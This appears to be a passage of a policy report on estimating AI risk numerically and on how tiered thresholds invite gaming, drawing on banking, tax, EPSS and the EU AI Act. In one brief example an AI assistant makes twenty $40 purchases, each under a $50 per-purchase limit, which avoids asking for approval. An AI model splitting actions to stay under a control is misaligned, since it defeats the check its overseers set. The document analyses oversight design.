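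### How to estimate the harm from an AI model

EPSS works well under conditions that AI mostly lacks. Its developers can check their predictions against thousands of exploited flaws every month. Software makers face no automatic duties when a flaw's score rises, so they have little reason to manipulate it. People who want a continuous score for AI risk have no such record of outcomes, and much of their information comes from the companies whose models they want to rate.

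They therefore build the estimate from parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a research organisation. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
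3. Estimate the four factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI capability, such as scores on hacking benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each factor, and how uncertain they are.
6. Have a computer draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them, which gives a range for the total harm.

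Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is $50 million. Experts then judge that an AI model would attract 20% more groups, let each group make 50% more attempts, and raise the success rate and the damage per success by 20% each. Together, these modest changes would multiply the yearly harm by 2.6, to about $130 million.

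A capability level can't show this kind of accumulation or how much a safeguard helps. Here, a filter that blocks half of the successful attacks is worth about $65 million a year. If two experts disagree about the total, they can find out which of the four factors they disagree on. Murray and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons to publish numbers.

Their own models suggested that AI systems available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

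### How wide are the estimates?

Multiplying the factors also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the true value of each of the four factors in the example is between half and twice their best estimate. If their errors are independent, the range for the total runs from a quarter to four times the central figure, or from about $32 million to $520 million. If they are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four factors at once, it could run from $8 million to $2.1 billion.

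Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of SaferAI's scenarios, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their answers varied much more on quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than on probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which regulators worry about most.

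To cover the other scenarios cheaply, Murray and colleagues had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but the models often predicted a smaller increase in quantities and gave narrower ranges of uncertainty. Narrower ranges aren't necessarily more accurate, and someone who saw only the models' answers could easily take the narrow ranges as a sign that the estimates were well founded.

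The most common objection to such models is false precision. A figure of $130 million looks like a measurement but rests on guesses about how criminals will behave. Murray and colleagues share this concern and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. But a label such as "High" rests on similar guesses without revealing them, while a range from $32 million to $520 million at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

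Leaving out the range would also give the wrong average. In the example, a few very bad outcomes raise the expected harm to about $185 million, above the central estimate of $130 million. If the experts' errors all go in the same direction, the wider range raises it to about $540 million. Poor knowledge therefore increases expected harm even when the central estimate stays the same, so a company that sets limits in terms of expected harm has a reason to pay for better research.

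Nuclear regulators already use expert estimates in this way. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a successful example, but notes that many AI risks have no precedent. Reactor experts, by contrast, can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail.

### Should AI risk limits be numerical?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. Risk thresholds are closer to what society cares about but much harder to apply reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose its capability thresholds, and mostly rely on those thresholds when it makes decisions.

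Caputo and colleagues want to define the tiers by numerical estimates where the data allow. They think cyberattacks are a promising place to start, because organisations already report incidents and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. If the error bars are too large, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would use capabilities only if scenarios don't work either.

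In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If an estimate were as uncertain as the one in the cybercrime example, a central figure of 2% would have a range of 0.5% to 8%, which includes both. Numerical limits at these levels would be clearer than the current wording of capability levels, but assessors could still place the same model on either side of them.

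The SaferAI approach does best on usefulness, but no one has yet shown that it predicts well. Testing it is difficult even in cybercrime, because its models estimate how much harm AI adds, and nobody can observe the same year without AI. The estimates also depend on benchmark scores, so half-hearted testing and saturated benchmarks can distort them, as they can distort capability levels.

### A score that changes while the system runs

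SaferAI's estimates change only when someone tests a model or revises the assumptions. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to keep updating a risk estimate once a system is in use. Their program predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, it identifies the likely source as the system's data, hardware or model, and updates a separate risk rating for each.

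In CENTRY, each source of risk has its own budget. For example, if the estimated risk from the model uses up the model's budget, CENTRY can change how the system uses that model. CENTRY therefore combines continuous scores with separate ratings for each source.

CENTRY has not yet had a real trial. Banerjee and Raju's mathematical proofs, including one that the system will stay within its risk budget, depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet. Their illustrative example shows how the method works, but not whether its ratings predict harm in practice.

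The method also can't measure harm directly, so it estimates risk from behaviour. Surprising behaviour is a reasonable warning sign, but it isn't the same as danger. A fraud tool that reliably helps criminals would be entirely predictable. Banerjee and Raju partly address this by letting people supply initial ratings and records of known problems and their causes, but the method then relies on human judgement again. They also acknowledge that their three sources leave out others, such as who uses the system and how well people supervise it.

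### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used Risk Reports instead of numbered safety levels to describe how dangerous its models are. It publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some it uses only internally. Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do, the safeguards in place and how well those safeguards work.

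The report must then assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This covers more than a capability level does, because a level describes a model before safeguards and leaves out the benefits. Anthropic must also report cases where it departed from the practices described in its previous report.

Company experts write the report, and executives approve it. When Anthropic commissions an outside review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a version with almost nothing removed and judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also comment on what Anthropic has withheld from the public. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days.

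The first reviews came from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage and found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. METR was much more critical of the part of the first full Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research.

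METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and hadn't properly considered that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the lack of any public sign in the months after the model's release that it had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which accounts for the expected corrections, still finds the report's support for its conclusion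 inadequate.

A bare statement that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold would have given METR much less to criticise. Because the argument was written out, outsiders could find a counting error, a weak survey and a gap in the reasoning, even though the conclusion was probably right. The result is encouraging about agreement on the conclusion, but not on the evidence for it. Whether such arguments predict risk accurately remains untested, because the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with both a very low risk and a moderately low one.

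Timing is a weakness. METR published its review in May, three months after Anthropic released the model, which was too late to affect the release decision. A report can also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the August 2026 edition describes the situation on July 15, which he considers a long gap at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which reduces the problem.

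Outside review isn't guaranteed either. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested a review for the August report. If no outside reviewer has seen the evidence, a long report can be harder to challenge than a simple level, because the company chooses which facts to include and how to present them.

### How tiers return

Most decisions about risk are yes or no. A security team patches a flaw this week or leaves it, and a company releases a model or holds it back. Using a continuous score for such a decision requires a cut-off, which divides the cases into two tiers. Banking regulators divided their detailed scores into several bands, and banks responded by shrinking at the end of the year.

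Organisations have done the same with EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes how they set one or more thresholds and give each range a label and a patching deadline. When version 4 replaced version 3, the number of flaws above a given threshold changed because the developers had added data on malware. A team that kept its old threshold could therefore have a different amount of work overnight, although none of the flaws had changed.

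The cut-offs can also give small changes in a score too much weight. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which the EPSS scores of an average of 677 flaws changed each day. Most of these changes don't matter, but a flaw close to a cut-off can switch between urgent and routine from one day to the next.

Even so, a cut-off on a published probability has an advantage over a fixed tier, because each user can choose it. Suppose a patch costs each of two companies $500 in staff time and disruption. If an attack would cost the first company $50,000, patching is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1%. If an attack would cost the second $1 million, the cut-off is 0.05%. CVSS's "high" band starts at 7 for both companies. EPSS users can also change their cut-off when their costs change, without waiting for a committee to redefine a category.

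Risk Reports still use categories, though less obviously. "Very low" is a level on a verbal scale, and Anthropic and METR could use it to mean quite different probabilities. A capability threshold can also still determine whether Anthropic must get an outside review.

A numerical limit could tempt AI companies more than EPSS tempts anyone in software security. If a regulator required costly safeguards for any model whose estimated harm exceeded $100 million a year, the model in the cybercrime example, at $130 million, would be over the limit. Its developer could bring the total down to $97 million by lowering each of the four estimates by 7%. Experts who can't tell whether the true figures are half or twice their best guess would have no grounds to object to a 7% change.

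## Which rules reduce the distortion at a boundary?

Regulators and companies that keep tiers can still reduce the distortion at the boundaries. They can make the jump in cost smaller, measure over a longer period, leave a margin for error, make the boundary harder to aim at, or have someone other than the company decide the tier.

### Smaller steps

In the notch model, a firm that wants to build x units above the threshold loses x²/2 in profit by stopping at the threshold, and it stops if that loss is less than F, the cost of the duties. With one firm for every unit of capability, the firms that stop lose a total of (2F)^1.5 / 6, or about 167 when F is 50.

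Now suppose the regulator splits the duties into K equal parts, each with its own threshold. Crossing any one line then costs F/K, and the total loss is

K × (2F/K)^1.5 / 6 = (2F)^1.5 / (6√K).

The formula holds if the lines are far enough apart that no firm gains by dropping past two of them. In the example below, they must be at least 5 units apart.

| | One step of 50 | Four steps of 12.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
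| Firms that stop at a line | 10 | 20 |
| Largest cut in capability | 10 | 5 |
| Total profit lost | 167 | 83 |

Four steps halve the loss, although twice as many firms end up at a boundary. Assessors will also have more borderline cases to disagree about, but each disagreement matters a quarter as much.

Smaller steps do little to deter relabelling. A firm at 300 that passes its product off as below the lowest line still escapes the full cost of 50. The regulator also has to decide where to put the new lines. Lines below the old threshold give some firms new duties, and lines above it mean some firms no longer have to keep safeguards that were once required.

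The best evidence for making burdens rise gradually comes from Pakistan, where wage earners stopped bunching below the old tax cut-offs after the 2008 reform replaced notches with kinks. Many AI safeguards are harder to make gradual than a tax rate. A company can monitor 20% or 60% of a model's activity, but half of a security system may not stop a thief. The AI Act already has one small intermediate step, since systems exempted from the high-risk class must still register.

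US regulators have proposed smaller steps in the capital surcharge for the largest banks. A systemically important US bank calculates two scores and holds the larger of the two resulting surcharges. On the second score, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points. The Federal Reserve's proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would reduce these "cliff effects", and Orrick (2026) gives the new step as a tenth of a percentage point. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets that crossed a line would then need $1 billion in extra capital, compared with $5 billion now. If banks behaved like the firms in the model, splitting each step into five would cut the loss from bunching by 55%.

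The smaller steps apply only to the second score, so a bank that joins the list still faces the full 1% jump. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) notes that changes in a bank's score will affect its surcharge more directly, so capital requirements may also change more often.

The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rule at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. If banks then shrink less at the end of the year, the cause will be hard to identify, because the proposal also changes how banks measure their size and lowers the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%.

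### Measuring over the whole year

The Basel Committee favoured replacing banks' year-end figures with an average of daily values to stop window-dressing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024).

Suppose a bank has a score of 235 for most of the year and cuts it to 225 for the last two weeks. Its year-end score is below the 230 threshold, but its daily average is 234.6. To get the average below 230, the bank would have to stay at 225 for more than half the year or cut its score by about 130 points for two weeks. An average of four quarter-end scores would be much easier to manipulate, since the bank could shrink on just those four days.

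Averaging a bank's size over time leaves the notch in place, so a bank near a threshold still has a reason to be smaller. But it has to be smaller for much of the year, which makes the financial system safer.

The main drawback is the work of collecting daily figures, so the Basel Committee (2024) asked for comments on applying the change to fewer banks. The IIF (2024), a trade association for financial firms, also disputed the need for the change, saying that the proposal didn't rest on robust evidence of window-dressing. The before-and-after comparison by Naylor and colleagues largely answers that objection.

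On October 16, 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window-dressing and opened a consultation on its scoring method. The Federal Reserve's proposal would also average some of the figures in American banks' scores over the year.

Averaging helps with quantities that go up and down, such as the number of people who use a model. It wouldn't help much with capability tests, because the average score from several half-hearted attempts is still too low. For agents, the closest equivalent is a limit on a running total. With an added daily limit of $200, the assistant that made 20 purchases of $40 each, all below its $50 limit per purchase, would have had to ask before the sixth.

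### Margins and alert levels

Google's early warning evaluations and the safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues propose are both meant to let a company act before a model reaches the real threshold.

A margin below the danger level allows for measurement error. Suppose the danger starts at a capability of 100 and tests have a typical error of 5. A model at 100 will score below 100 half the time. If the company acts on any score of 90 or more, it will miss this model only about 2% of the time. But a model at 95, which is below the danger level, will also get the safeguards 84% of the time.

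But a margin doesn't remove the incentive to stop short. If the full duties start at 90, the firms in the notch model will stop at 90 instead of 100, and their total loss will still be 167. If reaching 90 only triggers further tests that cost 2, few firms will stop there, but the original notch at 100 will remain.

Margins also have to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a developer retests after every fourfold increase in scale and requires each model to be at least a sixfold increase away from the next level. A model that only just passes can grow fourfold and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level at the next test. However, it is hard to know whether a model is a sixfold increase away, which is why Anthropic gave up that margin in 2024.

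### Discretion below the line

Regulators can also reserve the right to move a case into a higher tier even if it falls below the threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can put a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

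Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, computing power, autonomy and reach, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one benchmark. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore can't be sure of avoiding the extra duties.

This uncertainty weakens the incentive to stop just short of the threshold. In the notch model, suppose the chance of designation rises steadily from zero at a capability of 80 to certainty at 100. The expected cost then rises by 2.5 for each unit of capability instead of jumping by 50, and no firm gains by cutting its capability by more than 2.5 units. With the fixed threshold, some firms cut theirs by almost 10 units.

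The uncertainty also affects developers that never tried to avoid the threshold. A firm that always meant to build at 90 now has a 50% chance of facing the full duties and can't tell whether to prepare the safeguards in advance. Early preparation is one of the main arguments for having tiers.

Carey argues that the Act's flexibility undermines the legal certainty it was supposed to provide. It is unclear whether the Commission must consider every criterion in Annex XIII, and the Act does not assign weights to the criteria. The Act also defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable one. The Commission can change both the criteria and the 10²⁵ threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Carey concludes that developers can predict the procedure but not the outcome.

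The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing detailed reasons for each designation. Over time, though, those reasons would show developers where the Commission actually draws the line, and some would try to stay just short of it.

### Thresholds that move

Mehta proposes thresholds that change with the pace of AI development, so that requirements tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. The requirements would normally follow data from the previous few weeks or quarters, but a worrying test result could tighten them at once. A public index would show how fast the leading models were improving. Regulators would have to refer to the index when explaining their decisions, but they would not be bound by it.

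Mehta argues that a moving threshold would make it harder for developers to time their releases. But Mehta also wants requirements to rise gradually and predictably, and developers can plan around any threshold they can predict. If they can't predict it, they have the same problem as with discretion. For example, a developer might start a six-month training run aiming for a capability of 95 when the threshold is 100, only for the threshold to fall to 90 by the time the run ends. Mehta's proposal includes no experiments and doesn't estimate what this would cost.

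A model's score on Mehta's measure of risk also changes as other systems are released, which could be misleading. The measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Assessors rate autonomy and reach from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.6, scores 6 × 10²⁴. If a competitor then releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy rating falls to 0.25 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as it was.

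Indexing, which adjusts a threshold by a fixed formula, is more predictable and solves a different problem. The Federal Reserve multiplies measures of a bank's activity by coefficients that it set in 2015, so a bank's score rises even if the bank grows only as fast as the economy. If both grow by 4% a year, a score of 300 becomes 444 in ten years, which adds a full percentage point to the surcharge. The new proposal would adjust the coefficients every year for growth and inflation. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, argue that this only partly corrects for past growth. They published their analysis through the Financial Services Forum, whose members would benefit from a larger correction.

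For AI, legislators would have to settle the purpose of the systemic-risk class before they could write a formula for indexing its threshold. If the class is meant to keep covering equally capable models, the EU would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold would have to rise as training runs get larger.

### Who assigns the tier

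The fixes so far still let the company choose its own assessor. The table compares a company that shops around for opinions with a regulator that picks assessors at random. It covers the borderline recruitment tool, which 30% of lawyers would sincerely call exempt from the AI Act's high-risk class, and a clearer case, which 90% of assessors would exempt.

| Procedure | Chance of exemption, borderline tool | Chance of exemption, clearer case |
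| --- | --- | --- |
| Company asks three and uses the best answer | 66% | 99.9% |
| Regulator picks one | 30% | 90% |
| Regulator picks two, and both must agree to exempt | 9% | 81% |
| Regulator picks two, and a third settles any disagreement | 22% | 97% |

Randomly assigning assessors is enough to remove the advantage of shopping around. Requiring two assessors to agree is stricter, but it wrongly puts almost a fifth of the clearer cases in the high-risk class. Using a third assessor to settle disagreements avoids most of those mistakes, and the regulator has to pay for one in only 18% of the clearer cases and 42% of the borderline ones.

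Adding assessors can't fix unclear wording. Assigning them at random makes the result harder to manipulate, but two competitors with the same borderline product may still get different classes.

An auditor can check both a rating and the evidence behind it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but a developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor will often find a mistake only after the model is in use. The prospect of an audit can still discourage false ratings if the auditor has enough access to find them and the penalty is large enough.

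Mehta suggests borrowing another safeguard from banking. Banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, but international rules stop the result from falling below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Under the same floor, if an AI developer gave its model a risk score of 40 and the standard method gave 100, the developer would have to use 72.5. Mehta would have developers publish both their own score and the standard one, so that outsiders could see the gap. The floor depends on trained assessors all applying the standard method in the same way, and the experience with CVSS suggests that would be hard to achieve.

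Mehta would also weight testing hours by the testers' independence and access. Before any reduction for lack of independence, an hour with full access to the model's internals would count in full, and an hour with only the public interface would count as 0.2. The weights are placeholders, but the principle is useful because developers with fewer weighted hours would face stricter requirements, which would give them a reason to give outside testers more access.

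An easier measure is to publish how far each case was from the threshold. Nvidia's specifications made it easy to see that the H20 was 1.3% below a limit, and OpenAI already publishes many of its test scores next to the thresholds. If a company's models repeatedly scored just under a line, outsiders would know to examine those results more closely, though they would still depend on the company to have run the tests properly.

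### Which repairs have the best evidence?

The table ranks the repairs by how well the evidence supports them as a way to reduce distortion.

| Repair | Best evidence | Use in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Smaller or gradual steps | Piles disappeared after Pakistan's tax reform | Largely untested |
| 2. Measuring over the year | Strong evidence of banks' year-end cuts, but no results yet from the new rules | Untested for capability levels |
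| 3. Independent assignment | Outside reviewers found errors in Anthropic's Risk Report | Outsiders review some ratings, but companies still assign them |
| 4. Discretion | Banks just above a line cut less, perhaps because supervisors can overrule them | Available under the AI Act, with no measured effect on developers |
| 5. Margins | They reduce missed dangers in theory, but move the incentive to stop short | In use, with no measured effect on behaviour |
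| 6. Moving thresholds | Argument by analogy | Untested |

The first two repairs have the best evidence because tax offices and bank supervisors can measure income and balance sheets fairly well. These repairs are less suited to AI companies' capability levels, where the greater worry is that a company will test too weakly or describe the result too favourably. Independent assignment addresses that problem directly, so it deserves an early trial even though there is less evidence for it. A regulator could have two outside teams rate the same models before release, without seeing each other's ratings or the company's, and compare all three sets of ratings.
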